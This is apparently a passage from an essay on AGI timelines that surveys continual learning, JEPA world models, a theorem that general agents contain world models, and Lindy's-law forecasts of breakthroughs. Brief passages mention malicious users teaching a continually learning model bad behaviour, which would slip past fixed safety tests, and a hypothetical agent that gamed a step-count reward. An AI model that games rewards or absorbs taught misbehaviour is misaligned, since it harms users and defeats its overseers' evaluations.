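Byrnes also doubts experiments in which a model seems to have learned how to learn by watching another program. A player who watches a friend take an hour to find a monster's weak point can then beat it in five minutes, but has learned only about the monster. Byrnes suggests ending the recordings of the teacher before it reaches its best play, then checking whether the student overtakes it. One reader tried something similar on a small scale, with a network that imitated a rule for choosing between slot machines. The network had trained on 50 rounds and kept learning until round 100. This is a counterexample to the broadest reading of Byrnes's claim, but the rule only requires keeping a few running totals.

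### Can written reasoning do the job of new weights?

A model doesn't have to learn within one pass through its layers, because it can write down a thought and read it back. With 100 layers and 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the calculation can run through as many as a million layers in sequence. However, only the chosen token passes from the last layer back to the first. If the model chooses from about 130,000 tokens, each choice carries at most 17 bits, so a complicated new idea has to pass through a very narrow channel.

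Byrnes answers with a thought experiment. Researchers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data. They then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask questions that go beyond the books. He predicts that the model would fail. Textbooks explain matrices, rank and eigenvectors in terms of one another, so a reader who knows none of them can't understand the sentences. A student's brain changes over weeks of study until the same sentences make sense. The model's weights stay the same as it reads, and any notes it writes only add more text to the context window.

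One critic replied that reinforcement learning could train the model to write explanations suited to its own way of processing text, by rewarding those that helped later. The stored numbers for those explanations would then have much the same effect as new weights. This seems possible, but the critic agreed that current models were bad at writing such explanations and that the training might be very inefficient.

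The results of autumn 2026 favour the critic somewhat. Claude worked for weeks on the Riemann hypothesis with ideas absent from its training data. In March, Byrnes cited mathematicians' view that language models weren't producing useful new concepts, but the new code in the Unique Games proof weakens that evidence. He could fairly answer that both results rest on mathematics the models had already absorbed. The dispute is over how many new concepts a frozen model can build on one another before it gets lost, which nobody has measured.

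Another reply is that most work doesn't need such a stack. Byrnes himself says that someone who had read 2 billion lines of code could do METR's eight-hour programming tasks without learning anything new. If so, a frozen model could do a lot of skilled work, perhaps including most of Maya's. His argument is much stronger for his other example, in which AI systems are sealed in a data centre for the equivalent of 100 years and expected to develop new sciences.

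### The cost of a separate model for everyone

Some critics think continual learning is possible in principle but costs too much. In the discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one reader argued that a company would need its own copy of the model to learn from its work, and would have to start over whenever the developer released a better model. When new models appear every few months, few customers would pay for that. For the 70-billion-weight model, separate copies for 10,000 companies would take up 1.4 million gigabytes. The developer would also lose the savings from running many customers' requests through the same weights at once.

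LoRA makes the copies far cheaper, but a small add-on can store only a limited amount, and repeated training can overwrite that too. O'Neill and Partridge argue that continual learning costs more the more general a model is, so they expect many specialised models. The start-up Engram is betting on something similar. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, it wants to train a team's knowledge into the weights, so that a model has the knowledge of the company that an employee gains over several years. Both companies have a financial interest in being right.

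Cost probably explains why developers haven't offered even crude versions of continual learning to everyone, but it doesn't explain why research models still forget, since they don't have to serve 10,000 customers.

### Methods that change weights during use

Some newer methods do change weights while a model works. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), researchers divide the weights into fast and slow ones. After the model reads a chunk of text, the method adjusts the fast weights to predict it better, as in pre-training, then moves on to the next chunk. If W stands for the fast weights, each adjustment is

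W ← W − η · (slope of the error with respect to W)

where η sets the size of the step. Before release, the developers train the slow weights so that these later adjustments will be useful. The researchers tested models of up to 3 billion weights, which made as good use of longer texts as an ordinary transformer and ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens.

This is an efficient way to read a long document, but the model doesn't keep what it learns. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) explains that the fast weights in such systems are specific to one sequence of text, while the other weights stay fixed. Maya's colleague would spend all morning learning from one document, then start the next with none of that knowledge.

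Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, updates some parts of the network often and others rarely, so that fast parts can respond to events while slow parts protect older knowledge. The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the trade-off between adapting to new information and retaining old information. Suppose a fast weight moves halfway towards each new example, and a slow one moves 1% of the way. After five more examples on other subjects, the fast weight keeps only about 3% of what it learned from the first, since each new example halves what was there. The slow weight keeps about 95% of what it learned, but it had moved only 1% of the way towards that first example.

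Google built a model called HOPE this way, and it beat standard transformers on several benchmarks. Its versions had 760 million to 1.3 billion weights, hundreds of times fewer than leading models are thought to have. Transformer reports that Ali Behrouz, who led the work, doubted it would be enough for continual learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, thought the method probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". The tests also didn't measure whether HOPE could learn new skills in real settings.

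The method in *Learning, Fast and Slow* (May 2026) comes closer to Maya's job because its changes persist from one task to the next. It combines reinforcement learning with a changing set of written instructions. The model attempts a task and receives feedback in words. One procedure uses the feedback to rewrite the instructions, while another adjusts the weights. The instructions hold details of the task, so the weights don't have to change as much.

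This method needed as little as a third of the practice that ordinary reinforcement learning did, and it reached better final results. It also kept the model up to 70% closer to its original behaviour, measured by KL divergence:

D = Σ p · log(p/q)

Here q is the original model's probability for each possible output and p is the trained model's. If a model used to choose between two phrases equally often and now picks one of them 90% of the time, D is about 0.37. A 70% reduction would bring D to 0.11, which corresponds to picking that phrase 73% of the time. When the researchers switched tasks partway through, the model kept learning each new task under their method but stalled under ordinary reinforcement learning. This is the most encouraging of the three results, although people still supplied the tasks and feedback and ran the whole process as training.

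### What the leading laboratories expect

The leading laboratories have been more hopeful about continual learning than their products suggest. In August 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that somebody would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. As of December 2026, developers still normally freeze their models at release, so Douglas's prediction was wrong unless having models keep good notes counts as a satisfying solution.

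Demis Hassabis said in January that the problem "has not been cracked yet" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*). Turing Post noted that by summer he still named better memory among his main research interests. In September his colleague Koray Kavukcuoglu said the recipe was still pre-training plus reinforcement learning (Montti, 2026, *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called continual learning "the thing that we're building" in a March podcast, according to the profile that accompanies *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025).

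Researchers at smaller companies disagree about how hard continual learning is. In Patel's (2026) interview *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Beren Millidge, the technical head of Zyphra, was asked why the world might still have no superintelligence in 2036. He thought this unlikely, but his main technical explanation was poor generalisation combined with a failure to solve continual learning. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. His proposed cure builds on continual backprop, which regularly resets a few little-used units in a network so that it can keep learning. He has started a company, Oak Lab, to pursue this, but has yet to show it working in a leading language model.

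Even a working method would be awkward to release. A conference talk, *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), points out that many techniques for evaluating and aligning AI assume a fixed model. If the weights keep changing, a safety test in January may reveal little about the system customers use in June, and malicious users could teach it bad behaviour. A laboratory might therefore have a continual learner for some time before selling one.

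### What would show that the gap had closed

A convincing test would resemble Maya's six months. Researchers would place new employees, a frozen model with notes and a continually learning model in several companies whose procedures aren't public. All three would get the same documents and corrections, and nobody would select training data for the models. Halfway through, each company would change an important procedure. At the end, the researchers would test all three on recent work, work from the first month and the general knowledge they had at the start.

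The questions should require more than recall. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, a benchmark that tests whether a system can revise outdated beliefs, combine new facts with old ones, use a fact that is only indirectly relevant and recognise what it doesn't know. In Maya's office, such a question might test whether the system delays a payment to a firm the timber merchant has just bought, when nobody has mentioned the merchant's habits.

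The gap would be closed if a system improved about as much as a typical new employee does from the same experience and retained almost all its earlier knowledge. If a frozen model with notes could do this, the present method would be enough for continual learning on the job. If only a model that changed its own weights could do it, the claim that a new paradigm is needed would be right for this ability, because learning would have moved from before release to after it.

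Byrnes's prediction needs a separate test, because work in an invoice office may never require a new branch of mathematics. Training a leading model on data without linear algebra, then testing whether it could learn the subject, would be extremely expensive. Researchers could more cheaply invent a subject in which each definition depends on earlier ones, then have a frozen model read a textbook on it and solve problems. Suppose the model could handle definitions stacked 5 deep but failed at 20, however long it reasoned, while a copy trained on the same textbook succeeded. That would show that the limit Byrnes describes is real. Researchers could then study how many jobs require definitions stacked that deep.

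## World models and learning by acting

A system that kept learning after release would still need something useful to learn from. Pre-training relies mainly on text, which contains only what people noticed and chose to write down. Yann LeCun thinks machines should learn to predict how their actions change the world. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Rich Sutton think machines should learn from the results of their own actions. These proposals complement each other, because a machine that can predict the results of its actions needs to try fewer of them.

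LeCun, a Turing Award winner, left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that his new company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion in funding. He considers large language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

### Predicting a description of what comes next

In Push-T, a standard simulated test, a robot has to push a T-shaped block across a table until it matches a marked outline. A world model for this task would predict where the block will be after each push.

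One way to build such a model is to have it predict the next camera image. Some companies' world models produce images, including World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), which generates video and three-dimensional scenes. But most details in an image, such as the grain of the table, are irrelevant to where the block goes. In 2022 LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which leaves out such details. An encoder network turns each image into a short list of numbers called an embedding. A predictor network then uses the current embedding and an action to forecast the embedding of the next image.

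Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a small JEPA that LeCun helped to develop. Its embeddings have 192 numbers. It learns from recordings of images and actions, without any scores or rewards, and training reduces

L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · R

where ẑₜ₊₁ is the forecast and zₜ₊₁ is the embedding of the image that really came next. The first term alone would have a useless solution, in which the encoder gives every image the same numbers and every forecast is perfect. The second term, R, prevents this by growing larger when the embeddings fail to spread out in a bell-shaped cloud. The constant λ, usually 0.1, sets how much that matters.

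A weighted sum of the embedding's numbers gives an estimate of the block's position that correlates with the true position at 0.99, even though the encoder was not explicitly trained to record it. Another weighted sum estimates the block's angle, with a correlation of 0.90.

To plan, the robot also needs an image of the finished arrangement, which the encoder turns into a goal embedding. The program then makes up several sequences of pushes, uses the predictor to forecast where each would lead, and measures the squared distance from the goal. Imagine that embeddings had just two numbers and the goal was (8, 0):

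| Plan | Predicted result | Distance from goal, squared |
|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 1) | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| B | (8, 3) | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| C | (7, 0) | 1 + 0 = 1 |

The program keeps the best plans, tries variations on them and repeats. The robot carries out the first few pushes of the winning plan, takes a new image and plans again, so a bad forecast doesn't spoil the whole attempt.

LeWorldModel has only 15 million weights and plans in under a second, up to 48 times as fast as a rival built on a large vision model. Maes and colleagues also measured the error in its forecasts when they tampered with the scene. The error jumped when an object teleported, but a sudden change of colour had a weaker effect that could have been chance. This is roughly what a model for pushing blocks should do. However, LeWorldModel did worse than its rivals on the simplest task, moving between two rooms, and it can plan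 only a short way ahead because errors accumulate from one forecast to the next.

### From simulations to robot arms

LeWorldModel's first candidate plans are random. A newer model of similar size, *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026), makes much better plans by starting from sensible guesses. It is trained to suggest likely actions as well as to predict the next embedding. Over ten simulated tasks, it reached the goal in an average of 93.5% of attempts, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel. The gap was widest on the Transport task, at 83.3% to 2.8%. When the researchers moved the goals further away on four of the tasks, LeWAM's success rate fell to 46.2%, compared with 10.9% for LeWorldModel.

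LeWAM did less well on physical robots. It succeeded in 30 of 90 attempts at three tasks, while two established methods succeeded in 35 and 26. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. In these trials the robot carried out the suggested actions directly, without using the world model to plan, so the results provide little evidence for or against LeCun's main idea.

Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) is a better test of planning. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), reports that it learned from more than a million hours of video and then from under 62 hours of robot video. Researchers ran it on robot arms in two laboratories without training it for the tasks, and made 10 attempts at each task in each laboratory. It always moved the arm to the target position. It grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%, and it picked up and moved a cup in 80% and a box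 in 65%. For the pick-up-and-move tasks, people supplied a series of goal images, so they had already divided the work into steps.

These results from small systems are promising, and JEPAs might improve a great deal with the budgets that language models get. But Tech Times reported in June that, according to preprints from LeCun's own circle, current models were still brittle. Nobody has yet shown a JEPA that can do nearly as wide a range of work as language models.

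### Learning from consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI is running out of useful human data, and that imitating people can't take it far beyond what people know. They want agents that learn from the results of their own actions over months or years. The agents would use sensors and machines as well as conversation, and could develop ways of thinking that don't resemble human language.

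Silver and Sutton's most important proposal is to base rewards on the results of acting. When developers train a model on human feedback, a person usually judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. An expert might give a cake recipe a low score because it contains an odd ingredient, and the model would learn to avoid that ingredient even if the cake would have been delicious. Silver and Sutton would have somebody bake the cake and say how it tasted. A person would still supply the reward, but the agent could discover recipes that experts undervalue.

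They make a similar point about reasoning. An agent that learned to think from people of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and one that learned from people of 300 years ago would use Newton's physics. Like Archer and Wiltsche, they think people get past such ideas because experience corrects their mistakes.

The best support for their argument comes from mathematics. DeepMind's AlphaProof started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. The results of autumn 2026 are further evidence that learning from checked attempts can lead to ideas people hadn't had.

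A proof checker returns a result almost at once, though, while a cake takes an hour. A kitchen that bakes three a day gets about 1,100 results a year, and a drug trial may take years to produce one. Silver and Sutton accept that physical experience is slow, and suggest that this may naturally slow AI's self-improvement. A world model would help, because an agent that could roughly predict how a recipe would turn out might consider 10,000 recipes and bake only the 20 it expects to be best. Silver and Sutton propose this kind of planning, with the agent correcting its world model whenever a prediction fails.

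An agent that learned mainly this way after release would belong to a new paradigm, according to the earlier description of the present method. Silver and Sutton also call the change a paradigm shift, but they think today's technology, with well-chosen algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation for it. If they are right, the new paradigm mostly requires engineering and doesn't depend on an unknown principle.

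Sutton is stricter than most developers about where data should come from. On a Sequoia Capital podcast, he and his co-founder Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake".

### Do language models lack a world model?

The case for replacing language models is much stronger if they have no world model. Zidan and colleagues say language models generally lack a lasting representation of the state of the world. Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) argue more carefully in *Why We Need World Models for AGI* that, although these models represent some facts about the world internally, nothing in text prediction forces those representations to stay consistent as events unfold.

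They tested this with FLUX, a new game whose rules they wrote in ordinary language. They turned the rules into a simulator and trained agents in it by reinforcement learning. Those agents won about 79% of their games, while language models working from the text won about 11%. The language models made illegal moves and lost track of the state of play.

This comparison favours the trained agents, which had practised in an exact copy of the game. The experiment also shows that the written rules contained enough information to build a simulator. A fairer test would let the language model write one and use it, much as Astra wrote programs to predict what would happen in its maze game. Text prediction may not force a model to keep track of things, but reinforcement learning on checkable tasks puts some pressure on it to do so, because an agent that forgets which files it has changed will often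 fail the final test.

The clearest evidence of an internal model comes from Othello, a board game in which players turn over each other's discs. Researchers trained a small transformer on lists of moves such as "d3, c5", without giving it a board or the rules. They then tried to read the position of the discs from the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. According to the summary in *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026), simple weighted sums of the activations recover the state of the board with more than 99% accuracy. Others have found similar representations in models trained on chess moves, and the language model Llama-2 represents places and dates in a comparable way.

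Finding a board in the activations doesn't prove that the network uses it. Researchers can test this by altering the activations to represent a different board and seeing whether the network's moves change to match. An Othello board is also an easy case because the list of moves determines it completely, whereas a written account of someone pushing a block leaves out the friction, the exact angle and most of the table.

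Still, text describes many actions and their results, so predicting the next token can teach several things at once, as Zhu (2026) explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. Predicting the end of "she let go of the glass and it smashed" is practice at working out what an action will do. If the sentence begins with the smashed glass, predicting the rest is practice at working out what somebody did.

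Developers have also trained language models to be world models on purpose. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained a model on more than 10 million recorded interactions from seven kinds of digital environment, including web browsers, Android phones and command lines. The model reads what an agent has just done and predicts what the computer will show next. For example, when an agent runs a program that needs too much memory, the model has to work out the size of the data and produce the right error message.

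Agents that practised in these simulated environments improved more than agents that trained only in real ones. One reason is that developers can make the simulation harder, for instance by returning only part of a search result so that the agent has to look further. Training a model to predict environments also made it a better agent. So a system that predicts text can serve as a world model for computers well enough to train other agents, though this doesn't show that it could do the same for a physical setting such as a kitchen.

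### A theorem about general agents

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that under certain conditions any sufficiently capable agent must have learned a world model, no matter how its developers built it. They did this by showing how to extract the model from the agent's choices.

Suppose the table is slippery, so that a push moves the block only with some probability P, and you want to know whether an agent has learned P. You offer it a choice. It can press a left button and win if at most 70 of the next 100 pushes work, or press a right button and win if more than 70 do. You then repeat the question with 71, 72 and so on. An agent that is good at reaching its goals will choose the likelier outcome each time. If it switches from right to left at around 80, its choices reveal that P is about 0.8. By asking such questions about every action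 in every situation, you can reconstruct the rules of its whole environment. The error in your estimate P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in a row, and δ is its failure rate relative to a perfect agent. If δ = 0.1, the agent has at least 90% of the best possible chance of reaching each goal. With P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.19 for 11 sub-goals, 0.06 for 101 and 0.02 for 1,001. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore have learned a more accurate model.

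The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent observes everything relevant and always acts the same way in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions, though the model one can extract from an agent that acts partly at random is less accurate. It also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer kinds of goal than the original theorem required. The result doesn't apply to agents whose goals concern only the next step, which Richens and colleagues proved need no world model.

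In a small experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method worked even for agents that failed completely at some goals. But nobody has shown that a language model doing office work meets the theorem's conditions. One condition is that the environment's rules stay the same, and an office's rules change. The theorem also shows only that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

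The theorem supports LeCun's view that general intelligence needs a world model. Richens and colleagues think it also strengthens the case for building one explicitly, since an agent can't avoid learning one. But the theorem also weakens the argument that language models can't become general because they lack a world model. If a language model became general enough without having a world model explicitly built in, it would have learned one in the process.

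### Two approaches on one continuum

Dubois argues that language models are already world models of a very restricted kind. A world model has states, actions and a rule for getting from one state to the next. For a language model, he says, the state is the text so far, the only action is to add a token, and the next state is that text plus the token.

As a definition this proves rather little. The rule "add the token to the end" is trivial, as Dubois himself acknowledges, and everything the model has learned goes into choosing the token. His more useful observation is that researchers have already built systems between the two extremes:

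| What the model learns to predict | What it can learn from |
|---|---|
| The next token | Text from the internet |
| Several tokens at once | The same text |
| A summary of the text to come | The same text, with some preparation |
| Its own next internal state | The same text |
| The state of the world after an action (JEPA) | Recordings of actions and their results |

Developers can take most of these steps while still relying on the abundant text that made language models successful, but the last step is much harder. Dubois estimates that there are about 10 trillion tokens of text to learn from but only about a billion recorded examples of actions and their results, or one for every 10,000 tokens. He adds that nobody yet knows which architecture suits continuous physical states as well as the transformer suits text.

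The continuum Dubois describes still has a large gap in it. JEPA changes both the training objective and the source of the data, so it would count as a new paradigm by two of the four tests described earlier. But if Dubois is right about the steps in between, developers could approach it gradually and keep most of what they have. It would then be too strong to call language models a "dead end", even if LeCun is right about where AI should go next.

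### Who chooses the goal

In all of this work, the goal comes from outside the system. A person supplies the image of the finished arrangement in Push-T, and the theorem is about agents that receive goals. Zhu's introduction assumes that somebody provides the task and the reward. LeCun's 2022 design includes built-in drives, a little like hunger or pain, but the designers would choose them.

Silver and Sutton give a fuller answer, though their agents don't choose their own aims either. A user might give an agent a broad aim such as "improve my fitness", and a separate network would turn this into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. If the agent raised the step count by sending the user for walks at midnight, the user would complain and the network would adjust the reward to better fit the user's aim.

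They also mention a hypothesis they both helped propose in 2021, that maximising a single reward could be enough to produce intelligence. An agent that cared only about a bakery's profits would have to learn to buy flour, read reviews and keep the staff happy. This plausibly explains where intermediate goals come from, but the agent would still not have chosen to care about profits.

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) lists autonomous goal formation among the unsolved problems critical for AGI. Whether it is critical depends on the kind of goal. People don't choose their most basic aims either, such as satisfying hunger or curiosity, or winning other people's approval. But they are good at turning such aims, or an employer's instructions, into something specific and worth doing. For example, a scientist whose institute tells her to work on malaria still has to find a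 good question about it.

A system that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can would need this second ability, because many jobs involve choosing good problems. It wouldn't need basic aims of its own. David Deutsch would disagree, since he thinks that choosing one's motivations is what makes someone a general intelligence. But a program that picked its aims at random from a dictionary would have aims nobody gave it, and that wouldn't make it more intelligent. Deutsch would reply that a random pick isn't a real choice, but he would then have to explain what a real choice involves.

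Neither proposal yet shows how a machine would learn to choose good problems. The JEPA researchers hope that a higher-level planner will one day divide long tasks into sub-goals, but LeWAM already fails more than half the time when the goal is somewhat further away. Silver and Sutton suggest using rewards from the real world, such as carbon dioxide measurements for a climate agent, but no single decision about what to study would visibly affect the atmosphere. The agent would need to estimate, years in advance, whether a question was worth asking. Silver and Sutton expect better methods for estimating long-term value to help, but haven't said what those methods will be.

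## How long a missing breakthrough would take

Suppose the present method can't close one of these gaps, such as lasting learning or the choice of good problems. Many people conclude that AGI must then be far away. In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that this doesn't follow. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. AGI needs at most one more advance as big as the transformer, or as deep learning itself.
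2. The transformer is nine years old, and modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, is sixteen.
3. The time since the last advance of a given size is a fair guide to the wait for the next one.
4. Once researchers find the new method, companies can scale it up quickly.

Therefore, there is about a 25% chance that the missing method will arrive within three to five years.

Alexander doesn't commit to the first premise. He tells people who already believe it that it gives them no reason to assume AGI is in some vague, distant future.

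### From the age of an idea to a forecast

The third premise is a version of Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. One can derive it by supposing that somebody asks the question at a random moment between two advances. That person is equally likely to be at any fraction f of the way through the gap. If a years have passed so far, the remaining wait is a(1 − f)/f years. This is t years or less whenever f is at least a/(t + a), and the chance of that is

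P = t / (t + a)

For the transformer, a = 9, so the chance of a comparable advance within three years is 3/12, or 25%. Different starting points give very different waits:

| Last comparable advance | Age in years | 25% chance within | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to reason (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years | 18 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 81 years |
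| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years | 144 years |
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years | 531 years |

Alexander mainly uses the 25% column, which makes sense for someone worried about the next few years. But the same formula also gives a one in four chance of waiting more than 27 years for another breakthrough like the transformer. The rule is an equally good argument against being confident that the wait will be long or that it will be short.

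The rule can also be badly wrong in a single case. Alexander's list of landmarks has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer network in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. In 1977 the rule would have given even odds of an advance within 10 years, but the next one took 33. In 2007 it would have given even odds of an advance within 40 years, but it came after three.

The assumption that we are asking at a random moment is also doubtful, because people are asking about the next breakthrough during a boom. We could instead assume that breakthroughs arrive at a steady average rate, however long ago the last one was. Alexander lists four advances at least as big as the transformer in roughly 70 years, or one every 17.5 years. The chance of another within three years is then 1 − e^(−3/17.5), or about 16%. If we count only from 2010, there were two in 16 years, and the chance is 1 − e^(−3/8), or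 about 31%. Both counts start at an advance, which makes the rate slightly too high. So 25% is reasonable even for someone who distrusts Lindy's law, though four events are very few to base an estimate on.

Alexander treats Lindy's law as an upper limit on the wait for the next advance, because AI has gained researchers unusually fast. The next advance may be harder to find because researchers have already found the easy ones, but he says growth in the number of researchers usually cancels this out. Extra researchers help less, however, if most of them work on the same method, which Sutskever says happened during the age of scaling.

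### Which advances count

The answer depends more on the row chosen from the table than on the formula. Alexander places Yann LeCun in the transformer row because LeCun rejects language models but expects AGI to use deep learning. Alexander thinks Gary Marcus wants a bigger change, in which deep learning is only one ingredient.

David Deutsch's view doesn't fit any row of the table, because he thinks nobody has yet had the kind of idea that AGI needs. If we count the search for that idea from 1950, when Turing published his paper on thinking machines, the formula gives a 25% chance of finding it within about 25 years. This estimate depends entirely on Deutsch being right about what is missing.

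People also recognise big advances late. In 2018, few researchers would have considered the transformer as important as deep learning. LeCun proposed JEPA in 2022 and Google announced Nested Learning in 2025. If either turns out to be what AGI needs, the breakthrough has already happened and the remaining work is to develop it.

A bigger weakness in the argument is that the formula estimates the wait for any advance of the right size, while AGI needs a particular one. The transformer greatly improved language processing, but models' weights still stayed fixed after training. If only half of the advances of that size would provide what AGI lacks, the 25% chance within three years falls to about 13%.

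AGI may also need more than one. In January, according to Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026), the head of Google DeepMind expected to need one or two more breakthroughs. If there are two, and researchers look for both at once, the chance of having both within three years is 25% of 25%, or about 6%. Within nine years it is 25%. (This treats the two searches as independent, although one discovery could well help with the other.)

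### From an idea to a working system

It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT. Alexander says companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they already have the computers. If somebody invented a new method in 2030, a leading laboratory could quickly use it to train a model the size of a human brain.

The cost of computing supports him. In the discussion of Steven Byrnes's *Foom and Doom 1*, one reader roughly guessed that a brain performs 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. The reader estimated that this much computing costs about $200,000 and expected the price to fall to about $30,000 in five years. Even at the higher price, the $1.03 billion LeCun's company has raised would pay for about 5,000 such runs. But the reader thought cheap computing and growing investment could not by themselves justify more than about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years. The reader would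 go higher partly because a new method could build on language models. Alexander's rule gives a 10/19, or 53%, chance of an advance as big as the transformer in the same period.

A new method might need new data or time as well as computing power. A better architecture that learns from existing text could use today's data and chips almost immediately. One that learns by acting would need either recordings of actions and their results, which are far scarcer than text, or time to gather its own experience. More chips wouldn't supply those recordings or shorten that time unless somebody built an accurate enough simulator.

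### Whether laboratories are looking

Alexander's second argument is that the leading laboratories have little incentive to bet on something unproven because language models still improve with scale. He says that new paradigms have historically allowed scaling to continue after an old one stopped turning extra computing into better results. If scaling stalls, he expects "a few months of confusion" while the laboratories try proposals they already have, after which progress would resume where it left off. On this view, extrapolating from today's models is a good way to forecast AI even if those models never become AGI.

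Alexander applies Lindy's law to scaling itself in a companion essay, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that grows quickly and then levels off, like the total number of cases in an epidemic. Alexander agrees with the common claim that AI progress must eventually level off too, but asks when. According to Random Chaos's summary, he says scaling has been going on for about seven years, so the chance that it ends within the next two is 2/(2 + 7), or 22%.

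These two arguments are less compatible than they seem. By the same rule, there is an even chance that scaling continues for another seven years. If laboratories search seriously for the missing breakthrough only when scaling stops, they might not start until the 2030s. That delay wouldn't matter if scaling reached AGI first. But models could keep improving at mathematics and programming for years and still forget everything they learned at work. The companies would see scores and revenue rise, with no sign of scaling ending, while their models still lacked an ability AGI requires.

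Some people are already searching for the missing breakthrough. Safe Superintelligence, AMI Labs and Oak Lab exist largely to find it, and OpenAI is working on continual learning. A reader of Astral Codex Ten made a similar objection, pointing to the race between companies, but agreed that the companies would commit fully to the search only if scaling stopped. A few months looks much too optimistic if serious efforts have been failing for years, but if the efforts have been half-hearted, the nine years since the transformer make the problem look harder than it is.

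A critic in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* rejects this style of forecasting, arguing that one has to know what causes a trend to know whether it will last. In the critic's example, a driver who extrapolated from the moment of pressing the accelerator would predict that the car will exceed the speed of light. Alexander accepts that a good causal model beats Lindy's law, and recommends the law for cases where nobody has such a model. Nobody has one for the discovery of new paradigms, so I would use his numbers as a rough guide to how uncertain to be, not as a measurement.

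### How AI could shorten the search

All these estimates assume that people do the searching at about the pace they always have. Suppose instead that AI makes research 1.7 times as fast, as the forecasters who used METR's assessment of Anthropic concluded. With a steady rate of discovery, a 25% chance within three years becomes

1 − 0.75^1.7 ≈ 39%

If research were three times as fast, the chance would be 58%.

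Those figures are probably too generous, because AI doesn't speed up every part of the search equally. Suppose a search would take nine years, with three to find the right idea, four to write and run small experiments, and two to confirm the result on large computers. If agents make the small experiments ten times as fast, the search takes 3 + 0.4 + 2 = 5.4 years. To shorten it much further, AI would have to come up with the idea or make the tests on large computers unnecessary.

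Agents could also try far more ideas than people have time for. Researchers have published thousands of methods that nobody has tested on a good modern model, and an agent could implement several of them in a night. This kind of search doesn't require a large laboratory. VentureBeat reports that a 16-year-old produced some of November's solutions to combinatorial conjectures with an AI pipeline she ran from her laptop.

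AI could best speed up the search for a missing breakthrough where researchers know how to measure the gap. For continual learning, a program could train a small network on one task after another and score how much it learned and how much it forgot. Agents could then test thousands of learning rules against that score, much as models test thousands of proofs against a proof checker. Some of the winning rules would fail in larger networks, so people would still need to run expensive tests. But nobody has an automatic score for whether a research question is worth asking, so if research judgement is the missing breakthrough, AI can't speed up the search for it in the same way.

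### What forecasters expected in late 2026

Shane Legg, who had long given even odds of minimal AGI by 2028, now gives 65% for its arrival before that year begins. That leaves a little over a year. By Alexander's rule, the chance of another advance as big as the transformer in that time is about 11%. So even someone certain that AGI will come by then if no such advance is necessary can reach 65% only by putting the chance that it is necessary at 39% or less:

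0.61 × 100% + 0.39 × 11% ≈ 65%

Legg's forecast is therefore mostly a bet that the present method, with improvements, is enough to do what people can typically do.

Demis Hassabis shortened his AGI forecast over the course of 2026. Early in the year, heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reported that he expected AGI in five to ten years at the earliest. By June, in a conversation at Stanford (McDowell, 2026), he expected it around 2030, give or take a year. In October he said two to three years, or late 2028 to late 2029. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, a more demanding standard than Legg's.

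Hunt (2026), in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*, notes that it is unclear what technical progress led Hassabis to shorten his forecast. If he still thinks AGI needs one or two breakthroughs, he must expect them soon. That would be reasonable if each is about as big as training models to reason, an advance that is two years old. The formula then gives a 60% chance of one such breakthrough within three years, or a 36% chance of two if they are independent. If either has to be as big as the transformer, his forecast looks optimistic. At Stanford he also said that the one scientific surprise of the past 15 years had been how well transformers worked for language, so even he had not foreseen which method would go furthest.

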